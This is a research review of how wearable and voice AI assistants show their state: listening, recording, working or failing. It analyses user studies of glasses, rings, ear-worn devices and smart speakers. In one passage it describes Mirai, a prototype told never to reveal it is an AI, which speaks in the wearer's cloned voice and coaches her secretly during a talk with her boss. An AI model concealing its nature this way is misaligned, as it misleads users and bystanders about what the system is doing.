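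The written comments may be more useful to designers than the ratings. Participants often missed changes of color, which came up 13 times for the dot and seven times for the color display. They generally noticed and understood the orange flashes that signaled an error, but those who commented had missed the signal for a successful command. They noticed movement on the screen more easily than color. One person noticed that something changed when the car was listening but couldn't say exactly which color appeared.

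The same may be true of the inward-facing light on a pair of glasses. If so, the wearer might notice the light change without knowing what it had changed to. Blinking or movement would then be a safer way than color to distinguish "listening" from "recording".

This comparison does isolate a visual state cue, because the assistant was otherwise the same. It measured preference and understanding, but not the sense of control. The silent failures would have been a good chance to measure that, since a person whose car does not respond has good reason to feel a loss of control. Several participants complained about this when there was no visual feedback, and one wanted the system to say so whenever it had not understood.

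Most people still expect sound. Marinissen and Bazilinskyy also surveyed 151 people online about feedback from a voice assistant. Of these, 82 wanted both visual and spoken or other audible feedback, 49 wanted only audible feedback and 12 wanted only visual feedback.

### Vibrations while the assistant is talking

Working at Meta, Rajaram and colleagues built a voice assistant for Ray-Ban Meta glasses and tested two ways of using it with 14 people. In one, participants did everything by voice. They said "Hey Roger" to start or interrupt the assistant, and sounds indicated when the microphone was on and when an answer was loading.

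In the other version, they also wore a ring that detected taps and wrist movements, and a wristband with four small motors. They could tap to hear a reply again, skip ahead or ask for more. The wristband vibrated for three quite different purposes:

- **State cues** indicated that the assistant was listening or loading an answer, or that it would soon end the conversation because nobody had spoken.
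- **Confirmations** indicated that it had received a gesture.
- **Nudges** marked words in its speech that the participant could ask more about by tapping.

The nudges caused most of the problems. They were vibrations that came while the assistant was talking, with no sound because people in the pilot tests had preferred not to hear two things at once. The software picked out roughly one keyword for every ten words, so at 150 words a minute, users would feel a vibration every four seconds and have to make a decision each time.

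Several participants felt they had to tap immediately or lose the chance, even though they could replay the answer or ask about the topic aloud later. One described being "in a chase" with the system. Another compared the experience to multitasking between hearing and feeling, though a third said the vibrations kept them interested.

Confirmations had a different weakness. When a participant tapped on a keyword, a vibration acknowledged the tap but didn't indicate which word the assistant had registered, so she waited a few seconds to find out. In Bellotti and Sellen's terms, the cue covered capture but not construction. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the assistant repeat the keyword aloud so that people can correct it quickly. They also suggest a series of pulses that builds up before a keyword, to give people more time to decide.

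Participants interrupted the assistant 58 times when they had the ring and wristband, compared with eight times when they had only their voice. By this measure, the new version gave them much more actual control. Many had felt that talking over the assistant was rude, and a tap seemed more polite.

But participants didn't feel more in control with the ring and wristband. All 14 felt in control with voice alone, whereas with the ring and wristband they tended to feel that the system was leading the conversation. They also liked the voice-only version better (6.0 against 5.1 out of 7) and found it less mentally demanding. This may be partly because none of them had used the gestures before. Several expected to become more comfortable with practice.

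Another possible explanation is less favorable to the new version. Its gestures offered a few actions to choose from, and its nudges drew attention to topics the software had chosen. A person who spends two minutes responding to suggestions may cover more material and still feel that the conversation isn't hers.

This experiment can't establish how vibration affects the sense of control, because gestures, suggestions and several kinds of cue all changed together. The voice-only version also had state cues, which were sounds. The complaints about time pressure are mostly about nudges, which are suggestions. A vibration that means "the microphone is on" doesn't require a quick decision, so it might cause much less pressure, though it could still distract someone trying to listen. This matters for devices such as The Pen, the ear-worn prototype, which also has a vibration cue.

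### Vibrations while the eyes are busy

Vibration seems to work better when it competes with looking than with listening. In *Wearable Cue Design* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), participants responded to targets on a smartwatch that vibrated, a smartwatch that didn't, and a phone. They worked alone and then in pairs, where one person's targets depended on the other's responses. Occasionally, they also had to confirm a progress check as quickly as possible.

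On average, people responded to the progress checks in 530 milliseconds with the vibrating watch, 648 with the silent watch and 680 with the phone. This comparison included 13 people, and the vibrating watch's speed advantage was reliable. On the main task, the vibrating watch had no clear overall advantage. It seemed to help people with slow reactions most when they worked in pairs, and it may have slightly hindered the fastest.

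The design also shows how little a vibration can convey quickly. Targets came with a 500-millisecond vibration and progress checks with a 1,000-millisecond one, to make them easier to tell apart. But participants could not distinguish the two by length until 500 milliseconds had passed, when the average participant was about to respond. They were probably reacting to the start of the vibration and using sight to tell what it meant. A wearer would also have to wait to tell "listening" from "recording" by the length of a vibration.

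The cues in this experiment were content that participants had to respond to, and the researchers measured speed and accuracy but not whether participants felt in control. The results therefore support using vibration to get the attention of someone whose eyes are busy, but they are not evidence that vibration would make that person feel in control of an assistant.

### Letting the assistant choose the channel

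If the best channel depends on the situation, the assistant could choose the channel itself. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes a Google prototype for an augmented-reality headset that does this. One AI model uses the camera image to work out where the wearer is and what she is doing, and another estimates the noise around her. The software then decides what help to offer and whether to present it through sound, the display or both. It might show an icon in a noisy place, and it might let her accept a suggestion by nodding if her hands are busy cooking.

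Ten people tried the prototype in 12 everyday scenarios, such as reading a menu or visiting a museum, and compared it with a voice assistant that they had to ask for help. They rated the prototype's mental demand at 21.1 on a 100-point scale, against 65.0 for the voice assistant. They also preferred the prototype, by 6.0 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Usability ratings did not differ reliably.

The gap in mental demand is very large, but the choice of channel probably explains only part of it. Participants using the voice assistant had to decide what they wanted and put it into words, while those using the prototype only had to accept or reject its suggestion. Du and Lee attribute the prototype's lower demand to participants not having to form a question.

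The prototype was also slower, taking 28.5 seconds per interaction compared with 16.4, because it proposed an action and then waited for the participant's response. This is the middle case in Bellotti and Edwards's rule, in which the system proposes and the user confirms. Participants still preferred the prototype despite the extra 12 seconds or so per interaction, but they might feel differently if proposals arrived every few minutes all day.

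Du and Lee's comparison does not isolate the effect of showing users the system's state, because the prototype also differed from the voice assistant in who started the interaction, how the wearer responded and how the help appeared. Its cues mainly delivered suggestions. The reported measures don't include the wearer's sense of control, which would have been useful to measure because a system that speaks first could plausibly weaken it and waiting for a nod could strengthen it.

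Changing the feedback channel to fit the situation may work better for suggestions than for cues that show what the device is doing. If the sign for "recording" is sometimes a tone and sometimes an icon, a wearer who hears nothing can't tell whether the device is idle or has switched to the display. One fixed sign could be easier to learn, even if it isn't ideal everywhere.

### When the device itself attracts attention

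A cue works only if it makes the wearer think briefly about the device, and some researchers suspect that this alone weakens the wearer's sense of control. Morris, Danry and Maes (2023) tested this idea in *Wearable systems without experiential disruptions*, using a vest that simulated breathing. Small air pouches below the ribs inflated and deflated gently, close to the limit of what the wearer could feel.

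Twenty-eight people wore the vest while connecting numbered dots on a screen. Every 30 seconds, the vest changed either the speed of its breathing or the balance between inflating and deflating. Participants pressed the space bar whenever they noticed a change. At the end, they filled in questionnaires about their sense of agency and whether the device felt like part of their body.

Larger changes made people notice the vest more often but had no reliable effect on their sense of agency. The paper's summary links greater awareness of a device to a heavier mental load and a lower sense of agency, but the detailed results are weaker. Awareness had no reliable relation to mental load, and mental load had only a very weak correlation with agency (−0.10).

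Even that weak relation is doubtful. The usual test of a correlation *r* among *n* independent observations uses

*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With 28 people, a correlation of −0.10 gives a *t* of about −0.5, which is well within the range of chance. Reaching the reported significance level of 0.02 would take roughly 540 observations. The analysis therefore seems to have treated repeated measurements from the same people as independent, which makes a chance result look more convincing than it is.

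The lack of an effect on agency is also weak evidence. Participants rated their agency only once, after about 15 minutes of changes, so the rating couldn't vary with individual changes. They also couldn't control the vest, so asking whether their experiences with it were under their control is rather different from asking the same about an assistant that responds to commands.

The breathing was the vest's output, not a cue to what the vest was sensing or doing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a useful signal from an assistant would weaken its wearer's sense of control, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

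The finding about awareness is more useful for devices that sense all day. A faint, steady rhythm against the skin could indicate that a device is sensing, and a change of rhythm that it has started to store something. The wearer would be more likely to notice a large change than a small one. But the size and order of the changes, together with participants' meditation experience, explained only about 8% of the variation in how often people noticed the vest, so a designer could not rely on wearers noticing a change of rhythm.

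## Small trials of wearable AI prototypes

Experiments on a single light or vibration leave out most of what using an assistant is like, so some researchers build a whole working device and lend it to a few people. Four prototypes from 2025 and 2026 vary widely: an assistant that sits behind the ear for one task, a ring without a screen, a pair of camera glasses that can shop and send email, and a wearable camera that gives advice without being asked. People tried the first three, at most 12 in each study. The fourth's builders demonstrated it only in scenarios they had written.

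### Knowing when help begins and ends

Yonatan Tussa and Andy Heredia built the Pen for *episodic assistance*, which the user deliberately starts and ends for one bounded task. *Always-on assistance* instead comes from a device that senses continuously and is ready at any moment. In *The Pen*, they argue that always-on devices make it unclear when the system is active, what it can access and how other people can tell.

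The device looks like a pencil tucked behind the ear and contains a camera, a microphone, a speaker, a pressure sensor and a small vibrating motor. The user puts it on when she starts a task, such as washing dishes or assembling furniture, and takes it off when she finishes. She presses it once to take a photo, or presses and holds it to ask a question aloud. The device vibrates to indicate its state and answers in speech.

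Tussa and Heredia describe three boundaries between using the device and not using it. The physical boundary is putting it on or taking it off, the interactional one is pressing it, and the perceptual one is the vibration.

Six people aged 18 to 53 tried the Pen while reading or studying and while working out ideas at a whiteboard. Sessions lasted 12 to 30 minutes, with no other device for comparison. Tussa and Heredia told participants at the outset that putting the Pen on started a session and taking it off ended one. Taking it off felt final to participants and brought some relief, but they did not consistently treat putting it on as the start. They looked for a sound or vibration to signal that the session had begun, and one said the Pen felt active only after a press.

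Participants had heard the same rule about both moments, so the instructions can't explain the difference. More likely, an empty ear is a cue the wearer can check at any time, whereas a device behind the ear shows only that help is available. It is less clear why the press felt like the start. Pressing is deliberate, but the Pen also responds at that moment, so either the press or the response could have convinced people.

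The participants may have been right that sensing starts when someone presses the Pen, if it captures nothing before then. But if its camera also runs between presses, as one of the paper's captions suggests, a wearer who thinks sensing hasn't started is mistaken. The relief of taking the Pen off may also be unfounded. The parts that Tussa and Heredia list include no separate sensor for whether it is on an ear, so removing it may not switch anything off.

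Battery life was one reason for short sessions. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes an earlier version of the device that waited for the phrase "hey dotty". To last 24 hours, its 200-milliamp-hour battery could supply only about 8 milliamps on average, but listening for the phrase took 80 to 100, so the device ran for about two hours if it listened continuously. The team therefore planned for sessions that the user would start, such as a 30-minute walk. A larger battery would remove this reason for short sessions but not the arguments about privacy and control.

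It was also not entirely clear when the earlier version was capturing, so Tussa and colleagues suggested a light or vibration to signal this to the wearer and bystanders. The later Pen has a vibration cue, which only the wearer can feel.

Participants said they felt more in control because they chose when to use the Pen, though they were also interested in more proactive help. They also said that the camera sometimes needed several attempts, and that failures forced some of them to stop what they were doing. They felt uncomfortable using the Pen in shared settings, mainly because other people could hear them and because of how the public sees wearable cameras.

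### What six people can establish

Suppose all six participants took removal as a clear end. (Tussa and Heredia call the reaction consistent but give no count.) If the true share of people who would react this way is *p*, the chance that six out of six do so is *p*<sup>6</sup>. The lowest share that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

*p* = 0.05<sup>1/6</sup> ≈ 0.61

All six participants agreed, but the true share who would agree could still be as low as about 61% (one-sided 95% bound). If one of the six had disagreed, the bound would fall to about 42%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, derives the same bound for the mirror case, in which no errors are observed. The bound assumes independent observations, but six people recruited through local outreach may resemble one another more than future users will.

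A somewhat larger trial would not help much. If 11 participants all agree, the lower bound rises to 76%, and with 12 it rises to 78%. Reaching 95% would take 59 participants who all agree. Yet Caine's *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* reports that 12 was the most common sample size in papers at the 2014 meeting of CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

Small trials are better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. If a problem affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of six people runs into it is 1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or 88%. For a problem that affects 10%, the chance is 47%. The number of problems found also depends a good deal on who happens to take part. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), 60 people tested a design, and randomly chosen groups of five found anywhere from 55% to 99% of its problems. Every group of ten found at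 least 80%.

Even one confused participant in the Pen trial shows that a wearer can be unsure whether a session has started. A sound or vibration when the wearer puts the device on might remove the doubt, but the trial did not test this because it did not compare Pens with and without such a cue. The reported gain in control is also weakly supported, because the trial included only one device and participants had to compare it with assistants they remembered or imagined.

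### Knowing whether the work is being done

The Pen's predecessor answered a typical question in two or three seconds, so users had little time to wonder what it was doing. An agent that researches hiking trails and emails a poll to four friends takes much longer and can fail at more steps. In *AI at your Fingertips*, Zhao, Amores and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of longer task using a ring with a microphone and a vibrating motor but no screen.

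The user holds down a pad on the ring, feels a short buzz and whispers a request. When she lets go, she feels a double click. An AI agent then carries out the request using a web browser, email and other tools, while a second model checks that the agent hasn't stopped before finishing. At the end, the ring gives three short clicks for success or four long buzzes for failure.

Eleven people learned these signals and then delegated three tasks, in increasing order of complexity: emailing themselves a summary of meeting notes, the task involving the trails and the poll, and turning stock data into a slide presentation. For each task, they first received only vibrations and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Zhao and colleagues then replayed the interaction with spoken updates, and finally showed the result on a screen.

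With vibrations alone, participants were fairly sure that the system had received their request, with averages of 6.5, 6.4 and 5.7 from the simplest task to the most complex. They were much less sure that the agent had carried it out correctly (4.5, 3.7 and 3.7). One participant could tell that the ring had heard the request but not whether a buzz marked the end of the task or a step within it. Another couldn't tell the vibration patterns apart at all while simulating driving. Trust also depended on who would see a mistake. One person worried far more about a message to a manager than about one to friends.

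A better motor might solve part of this problem, and a later version of the ring has sharper vibrations. But even if everyone recognized the three clicks, they would learn only that a language model had classified the job as a success based on the agent's log, not which trails the agent chose or whom it emailed.

Participants' confidence in the result was about two points higher with spoken updates, reaching 6.2 for the simplest task and 5.5 for the most complex. They could hear that the agent had understood them, for instance that it was looking up trails on the right website, so the speech added information as well as sound. Some also found it reassuring to hear the agent recover from an error. However, the spoken updates always came second, after participants had already been through the interaction once, so the order may explain some of the increase.

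The agent completed every task in the study, so participants who received only vibrations were underconfident, and speech made their confidence more accurate. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that speech helps people judge an agent's work, because hearing "task complete" after a failed task could well raise confidence too. To test whether speech improves judgment, researchers would need to include tasks that the agent got wrong and see whether confidence fell.

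To improve the vibrations, several participants proposed simple counts, such as one buzz for listening and three for done. One wanted a heartbeat that sped up as the agent neared the end of its task. This is an appealing replacement for a progress bar, but an agent often can't know how much work is left. Another participant wanted no vibration during a 30-minute job. Some of the patterns participants drew were more complex than those they had just failed to tell apart.

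Silence is harder to interpret when the device cannot vibrate. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Gemini Live, which receives audio and about one image per second. When the wearer requests a task, Gemini passes it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use the wearer's email, calendar and browser. Four of the researchers used the system in their daily lives in February and March 2026 and made 555 spoken requests. They often found it hard to tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed.

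Their log shows why waiting didn't settle the matter. About 2% of requests never got a reply, and the median reply took 12.2 seconds. If *f* is the share of requests that get no reply, and *S*(*t*) is the share of successful replies that take longer than *t* seconds, the chance that a silent request has failed is

*f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *S*(*t*)]

After 12.2 seconds, about half of the successful replies are still to come, so the chance that the request has failed is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5), or about 4%. That chance passes 50% only when about 98% of successful replies would have arrived. The wearer must therefore either wait almost as long as her slowest reply has ever taken or interrupt a job that is probably fine. A brief update every few seconds, like those from the in-car assistant that Kirmayr and colleagues tested, would remove most of this uncertainty.

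The four researchers found waiting through this silence less stressful than waiting on a phone, because they could go on brushing their teeth or cooking and didn't have to watch a loading symbol. They were content to delegate small errands this way, but checked purchases and emails to important contacts on a screen.

Users also often didn't know in advance whether a request would work, which one called a "lottery". Unlike an app, glasses with a general-purpose agent have no menu listing what they can do, and the agent's abilities are too many and too variable to list aloud. The glasses therefore fail to meet Bellotti and Edwards's first principle, to inform users of what the system can do, and it's not obvious how to fix this by voice alone.

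### Feeling in control of glasses and a phone

In an earlier laboratory study, 12 other people tried VisionClaw. This was the only trial of the four prototypes with a proper comparison. Participants did four tasks with each of three systems: VisionClaw, a phone with the same kind of agent but no view of the surroundings, and glasses that could see and answer questions but not act. The tasks were to save a receipt as a note, draft an email to the author of a printed paper, look up a book and perhaps add it to a shopping cart, and control a smart light bulb.

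| | VisionClaw | Phone with agent | Glasses that only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control of the system's actions (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 5.67 | 4.67 |
| Confident that the task was done correctly (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 5.00 | 5.08 |
| Tasks done successfully | 85.4% | 89.6% | 97.9% |

People felt most in control with the phone, though only the difference between the phone and the glasses that could answer but not act was statistically reliable. Liu and colleagues write that VisionClaw gave people more perceived control than those glasses, and suggest that reducing effort can increase the sense of control. Their corrected test doesn't support the difference between VisionClaw and those glasses (*p* = 0.19).

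The reliable difference is also hard to interpret. Participants rated how much they felt "in control of the system's actions", but the glasses that only answered questions took none. Participants using them had to do the work by hand on a phone, so the low score may partly reflect annoyance. The phone differed from VisionClaw in several ways at once: it had a screen, it had no visual input, and people had to spell out what they wanted. Some complained about having to explain everything, though doing so may also have made them surer of what the agent would do.

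More worryingly, participants were equally confident with all three systems, although VisionClaw failed most often. Its failures were mainly in note-taking, where it succeeded for only seven of 12 people because the camera had trouble with the small print on receipts. The differences in success could be due to chance, and participants rated their confidence once per system, not once per task. Still, their ratings gave no sign that they had noticed VisionClaw's additional errors, whereas the ring's users doubted work that was correct. If the glasses had read back the total before saving it, people could have checked it against the receipt.

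VisionClaw's advantages were in speed and effort. Averaged over the four tasks, people took 13% less time with VisionClaw than with the phone and 37% less than with the answering glasses. The time difference between VisionClaw and the phone was not reliable on any single task.

### Help that nobody asked for

VisionClaw senses continuously during a session but acts only on request. *Mirai* (Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that speaks without being asked. Its camera and microphone run all the time, and software compares what the wearer is doing with goals she has set, such as eating well. If she reaches for a soda, she hears a short objection through her headphones in a clone of her own voice.

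Mirai's software can prompt a remark when the scene first becomes relevant to a goal, and then only at every third time step while it stays relevant. A language model then determines whether Mirai speaks at once, waits or stays silent. The wearer can't see any of these steps, so if she picks up a chocolate bar and hears nothing, she can't tell whether Mirai missed it, classed it as acceptable or is waiting for someone else to stop talking.

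The cloned voice makes the system's part in events harder to recognize. The model is instructed never to say that it is an AI assistant, and it speaks in the first person. The wearer knows that she set it up, but a voice that sounds like her own thoughts can obscure what the system is doing, which a state cue is meant to show. Fang and colleagues ask whether hearing an idealized version of oneself helps people adopt good habits or creates an inner conflict. In one of their scenarios, the voice coaches the wearer while she asks her boss for a promotion, and the boss has no way of knowing.

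Nobody outside the team tested Mirai in a user study. The evidence is three scenarios and a measured response time, which averaged under one second over 100 interactions. The team wrote the scenarios and their good outcomes, so they show what the device is for but not whether people would welcome it, follow its guidance or take it off. The team suggests an indicator light to make the sensing more transparent but didn't build one into the prototype.

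There is still a fairly strong case for assistants that speak unasked. Someone reaching for a soda out of habit won't stop to ask for advice, so a device that waits for a request won't speak in time to help. In their paper on timing, Fang and colleagues argue that such a nudge works partly because it is unexpected. They also argue that well-timed help strengthens a person's agency, while frequent or badly timed help makes the person dependent on the system.

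This need not conflict with the aim of making assistants predictable. A smoke alarm startles people even when they know what sets it off. A wearer could likewise know that Mirai will advise against sweets without knowing when. But she would need to know the rule, which is spread over two language models that she can't inspect.

### Before, during and after an action

| Device | Before it acts | While it works | Afterward |
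|---|---|---|---|
| The Pen | No clear sign that a session has begun until the user presses it | A vibration reports its state | A spoken answer |
| Ring, vibration only | A short buzz when the user touches the pad | A double click when she lets go | Three clicks for success, four long buzzes for failure |
| Ring with speech | The same buzz | Spoken progress, including recovery from errors | A spoken account of what it completed |
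| VisionClaw | No sign of whether it can do the task | Often silence | Spoken confirmation |
| Mirai | Nothing | A remark in the wearer's cloned voice | Sometimes praise for a good choice |

As their builders describe them, the four prototypes confirm what they have done but offer almost no feedforward. None routinely tells the user what it is about to do and waits for her to agree. This hardly matters for the Pen, because a user whose question is misunderstood can ask again. It matters much more for the ring and VisionClaw, which can send messages to other people, because a confirmation comes too late to stop an email from going to the wrong friend.

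The ring's participants found it tiring to put a complicated request into one perfect sentence, and one said that planning a hike should be a conversation. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent ask a follow-up question, such as whether the user wants the hardest trail or the easiest. This would fit Bellotti and Edwards's rule about doubt, but users would no longer be able to give the device a job and forget about it, which was its intended benefit.

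### Episodic or always-on

Tussa and Heredia argue for episodic assistance because it gives the wearer more control over when the device is used, spares people in a shared workplace from persistent sensing, and has an obvious end. They add that people with visual impairments might prefer to put on a device for shopping or finding their way rather than have one running all day. They acknowledge that the user has to notice that she needs help, put the device on and press it, and that participants in their study still wanted it to do more by itself.

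Liu and colleagues describe help that the glasses couldn't have given if the user had to start each session deliberately. One of them realized during a casual conversation that it was worth keeping and told the glasses to save it, which worked because they were already listening. Another asked about a printed paper that had moved out of view, and the system used an earlier picture. An episodic device can't recover what happened before the user put it on. But the glasses were also recording the other person in the saved conversation before anyone had decided to keep it.

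In practice, the two approaches were more similar than their names suggest. VisionClaw's four users logged 118 sessions over 55 days of use, with a median length of 16 minutes and an average of about 28 minutes of logged time a day. The Pen's sessions lasted 12 to 30 minutes. VisionClaw's users knew exactly how it worked and had a professional interest in it, so their tolerance for an always-on device is a poor guide to other people's, and even they listed battery life among its problems.

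Designers could also decide separately how long the device senses and who starts the help, two choices that are combined in the debate. The Pen has bounded sessions and responds to a press. VisionClaw senses throughout a session and responds to requests, while Mirai senses throughout and speaks first. None of the four has bounded sessions in which the assistant may speak first, though Du and Lee's headset came close in short laboratory scenarios. Such sessions might suit the participants in the Pen study, who liked a clear end but wanted more proactive help. A student could put the device on for an afternoon's reading, let it interrupt when she seems stuck, and take it off at dinner. Mirai's snack-counter advice could work the same way for someone who knows when she is likely to be tempted.

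An assistant could change how freely it speaks within a session. Gao and colleagues suggest that a wearer may want detailed guidance while learning a task, occasional reminders later and sometimes no help at all, and that the system should not treat one dismissal as a permanent preference. Yuan and colleagues also want users to be able to adjust or reject proactive behavior. Gao and colleagues would judge such systems by whether people can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while carrying on with what they are doing. The trials mostly recorded how people felt, so they tested rather little of this.

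On present evidence, episodic use seems to make it clearer when sensing has ended, while always-on use seems better at catching what nobody planned for. It is unclear whether either makes people feel more in control, because no trial gave people the same assistant in both forms.

Agents also complicate the Pen's best result. If a device only answers questions, its wearer can reasonably feel that taking it off ends its activity. But if she has just asked an agent to send a poll to her friends, the task may still be running on her phone or in a data center after she puts the device in her pocket. An episodic device with an agent would need to indicate, as she takes it off, that a task is still running and how to stop it.

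## Diaries, interviews and recordings from daily use

Most people who tried those prototypes used them for a single session. Owners of phones, smart speakers and health trackers have had months to form habits, stop paying attention and settle on wrong ideas about how their devices work. Researchers have studied this through diaries and interviews, and some have also examined what the devices recorded. The recordings can differ from owners' accounts, because people can report only the sensing they noticed.

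### Less control in exchange for more help

In 2003, Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey compared three ways for a mobile phone to adapt to its owner. With *personalization*, the owner changes settings such as the ringer herself. With *passive context-awareness*, the phone notifies her when her situation changes, for example when she enters a lecture hall, and she decides whether to silence it. With *active context-awareness*, the phone silences itself.

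*Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices* (Dey and Häkkilä, 2008) describes the study by Barkhuus and Dey, who divided participants into three groups, one for each approach, and told every group about the same services, some real and some hypothetical. Every day, participants reported how they would have used each service, whether it would have been useful and what worried them about it. Interviews followed at the end.

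Participants felt less in control with either kind of context-awareness than with personalization. They still preferred the context-aware services, so Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will give up some control if a service is useful enough. Dey and Häkkilä add that anyone who carries a mobile phone has already accepted a similar trade-off, since other people can call at any time.

The diaries tied people's answers to real days, which is better than asking them about a typical week. But the services were imaginary, so participants could judge when an automatic ringer would have helped without ever having it silence a call they were waiting for. Each group also considered only one approach, so nobody chose between them. The study is good evidence of what people expect to like, but weaker evidence that they would accept the loss of control after the phone had made a few mistakes.

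Some of that loss of a sense of control may have come from a lack of feedback rather than from automation. With the more active services, participants didn't see how they would know that the phone was doing something for them, what it was doing or why. Bellotti and Edwards wanted systems to show these things. A message such as "Silenced for your 2 p.m. lecture" on an active phone might have reduced the loss, but the study did not compare versions with and without such a message.

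By contrast, *Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users* reports a feasibility study in which people were willing to let a phone configure itself and did not feel a loss of control. One technique it describes takes the phone's settings from the owner's calendar. Owners write their own calendars, so they can probably predict what the phone will do, which is harder when a phone relies on sensors.

A thermostat can become hard to understand in the same way. The Nest thermostat learns when people are at home and changes the target temperature to suit, which makes a temperature display less helpful. *Breaching the future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which Nest users often had trouble understanding the thermostat's behavior.

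Nilsson and colleagues showed 32 people deliberately extreme stories about automated homes. In one, a house opens its windows to regulate the temperature without showing the occupant what information it used, so the windows seem to him to open at random. Participants expected such a home to make its behavior understandable, follow social norms, coordinate with its occupants and leave them in control. Most participants worked at a university and the rest were attending a technology festival, so other people might rank these expectations differently.

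### Who is to blame when the wash fails

People who delegate a task also have expectations about who is responsible for the result. *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances* (Kianzad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses "accountability" to mean taking responsibility for an outcome. This is narrower than the visibility to other people that Bellotti and Edwards meant by the term.

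Fifteen people watched videos of someone talking to a smart washing machine, which worked in one of four ways:

- **Automation:** the user says what she wants, such as a quick wash, and the machine picks a cycle and tells her.
- **Recommendation:** the user describes the clothes, and the machine offers two cycles.
- **Instruction:** the machine has her examine the clothes, then explains several options and the reasons for them.
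- **Command:** she specifies the cycle, and the machine runs it.

The clothes came out dirty in every video. The easy job was muddy laundry, and the hard one was a valuable wool sweater with wine stains. Participants ranked the four machines by how responsible each was for the failure.

They held the command version least responsible. It ranked reliably below automation and recommendation for both jobs, and below instruction for the easy job. The other three did not differ reliably. The paper's summary suggests that machines that justified their recommendations were blamed less, but the comparison between recommendation and instruction doesn't support this (*p* = 1.0 for both jobs).

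Interviews with eight of the participants still make the idea plausible. One said that after the instruction version, a failure would be the user's fault, because the machine had explained the consequences beforehand. Another thought a machine that understood the situation was more responsible.

If the first participant's reaction is common, wearers who approve a coffee order without hearing what is in it take on the blame for a wrong drink but are no better able to catch the mistake. Designers could easily overlook this drawback of asking for confirmation.

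Participants tended to be most satisfied with automation, though the differences could be due to chance. In the interviews, they said they wanted speed for routine washing and detailed guidance for expensive clothes, and several expected to switch to short commands once they had learned what the machine could do. The drivers who tried the talkative in-car assistant expected a similar change in their own use.

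The participants were reacting to videos, not to damage to their own clothes. But 60% of them said that an ordinary washing machine without AI had once damaged their clothes and that they had mostly or completely blamed the machine.

### What owners think their speaker records

Smart speakers have been in homes long enough for researchers to study how people use them every day. A speaker processes sound locally until it detects its wake word, then sends what follows to the manufacturer's servers. To understand what the speaker is doing, an owner therefore has to distinguish listening from recording and know how long the company keeps the recordings.

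For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) asked 17 smart speaker owners to keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker and decided against it. Both groups were unsure whether the speakers were always recording. Many people reasoned that a company couldn't store everything, because the amount of data would be enormous and hardly any of it would be interesting. One owner kept his speaker even though he assumed it recorded everything in case the company found a use for it later.

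Neither belief came from anything the speaker had shown them. Three owners did have some evidence, since they had looked at the log of their recordings and found only commands. That is a sensible check, but it depends on the log being complete. One person who had decided against buying a speaker said seeing the log wouldn't change her mind.

In a larger survey, *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues asked 116 owners about things they had actually said to their devices, sometimes many months earlier. The researchers built a browser extension that retrieved recordings from each owner's account and played the owner up to five of them, chosen at random. The researchers never heard the recordings.

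At the time, Amazon and Google kept recordings indefinitely unless the owner deleted them. Just under half of the participants (48.3%) knew this, while 41.4% thought the companies saved recordings only temporarily, 4.3% thought they saved none and 6.0% were unsure. More than half (56.0%) didn't know they could view their past recordings online. Among those who did know, 45.0% were unaware they could also delete them there.

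Only 8% had ever deleted a recording, but 44.8% wanted to delete at least one when the extension played the recordings back. One parent was shocked to hear a son's voice. Most people, then, had never thought about whether to keep their recordings, and counting deletions alone would have made them seem content. However, just over half didn't want to delete anything they heard, and many said the recordings were too mundane to matter.

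### A button few owners press

These speakers usually have a button that turns off the microphones. Eleven of the 17 owners in the diary study knew what it was for. Three knew there was a button but not how it worked, and three had never noticed it. Only two had used it, and the one who used it more did so to stop a child from playing with the speaker.

The 95% interval for two out of 17 is about 1% to 36%, so the survey gives a better estimate. When Malkin and colleagues asked an open question about what people had done to protect their privacy, 7.8% described turning off the microphone or unplugging the speaker. This figure may leave out people who muted their speaker for other reasons or didn't think of it while answering.

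The interviews explain the low numbers better than the survey does. Four owners said that muting would defeat the purpose of a device they had bought to use hands-free, because they would have to walk over and press the button again to unmute it. Two others guessed that the button silenced the speaker's voice, like the mute button on a television remote. A few tried to mute the microphone with a spoken command, which didn't work.

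Some owners doubted that the button did anything. One of the two who had used it pointed out that the only sign the speaker had stopped recording was that it had stopped responding. Nine owners first thought of unplugging a speaker to make it stop listening. One considered this safer because she understood electricity but not what the button was doing "behind the scenes".

She preferred the control whose effect she could work out for herself. This complicates the finding by Ahmad and colleagues that people trust built-in physical controls, because a device's owner can't tell whether a physical button cuts power to the microphones or only makes the software ignore them.

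None of the diaries described trying to keep anything private from the speaker. All the owners had thought carefully about where to put it, and 12 had moved it to find the best spot, but none mentioned privacy as a consideration. They wanted it to pick up their voices from as much of the home as possible. Many had also narrowed their use to music, alarms and a few other routines after testing what the speaker could do. People who use a speaker this way have little reason to look into what else it is doing.

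### Recordings nobody meant to make

A speaker sometimes mistakes other sounds for its wake word and starts recording. One owner in the survey had trouble with their Amazon Echo when a friend named Alexa visited.

Participants could tell from the playback which recordings were accidental. They classed 1.72% as television, music or similar audio and 2.93% as noise. In 6.33% of the rest, someone was speaking but not to the device. Together, that is

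0.0172 + 0.0293 + (1 − 0.0465) × 0.0633 ≈ 0.107

or nearly 11% of the recordings. The true share of accidental recordings was probably higher, because the extension skipped those that the assistant had already recognized as unintended.

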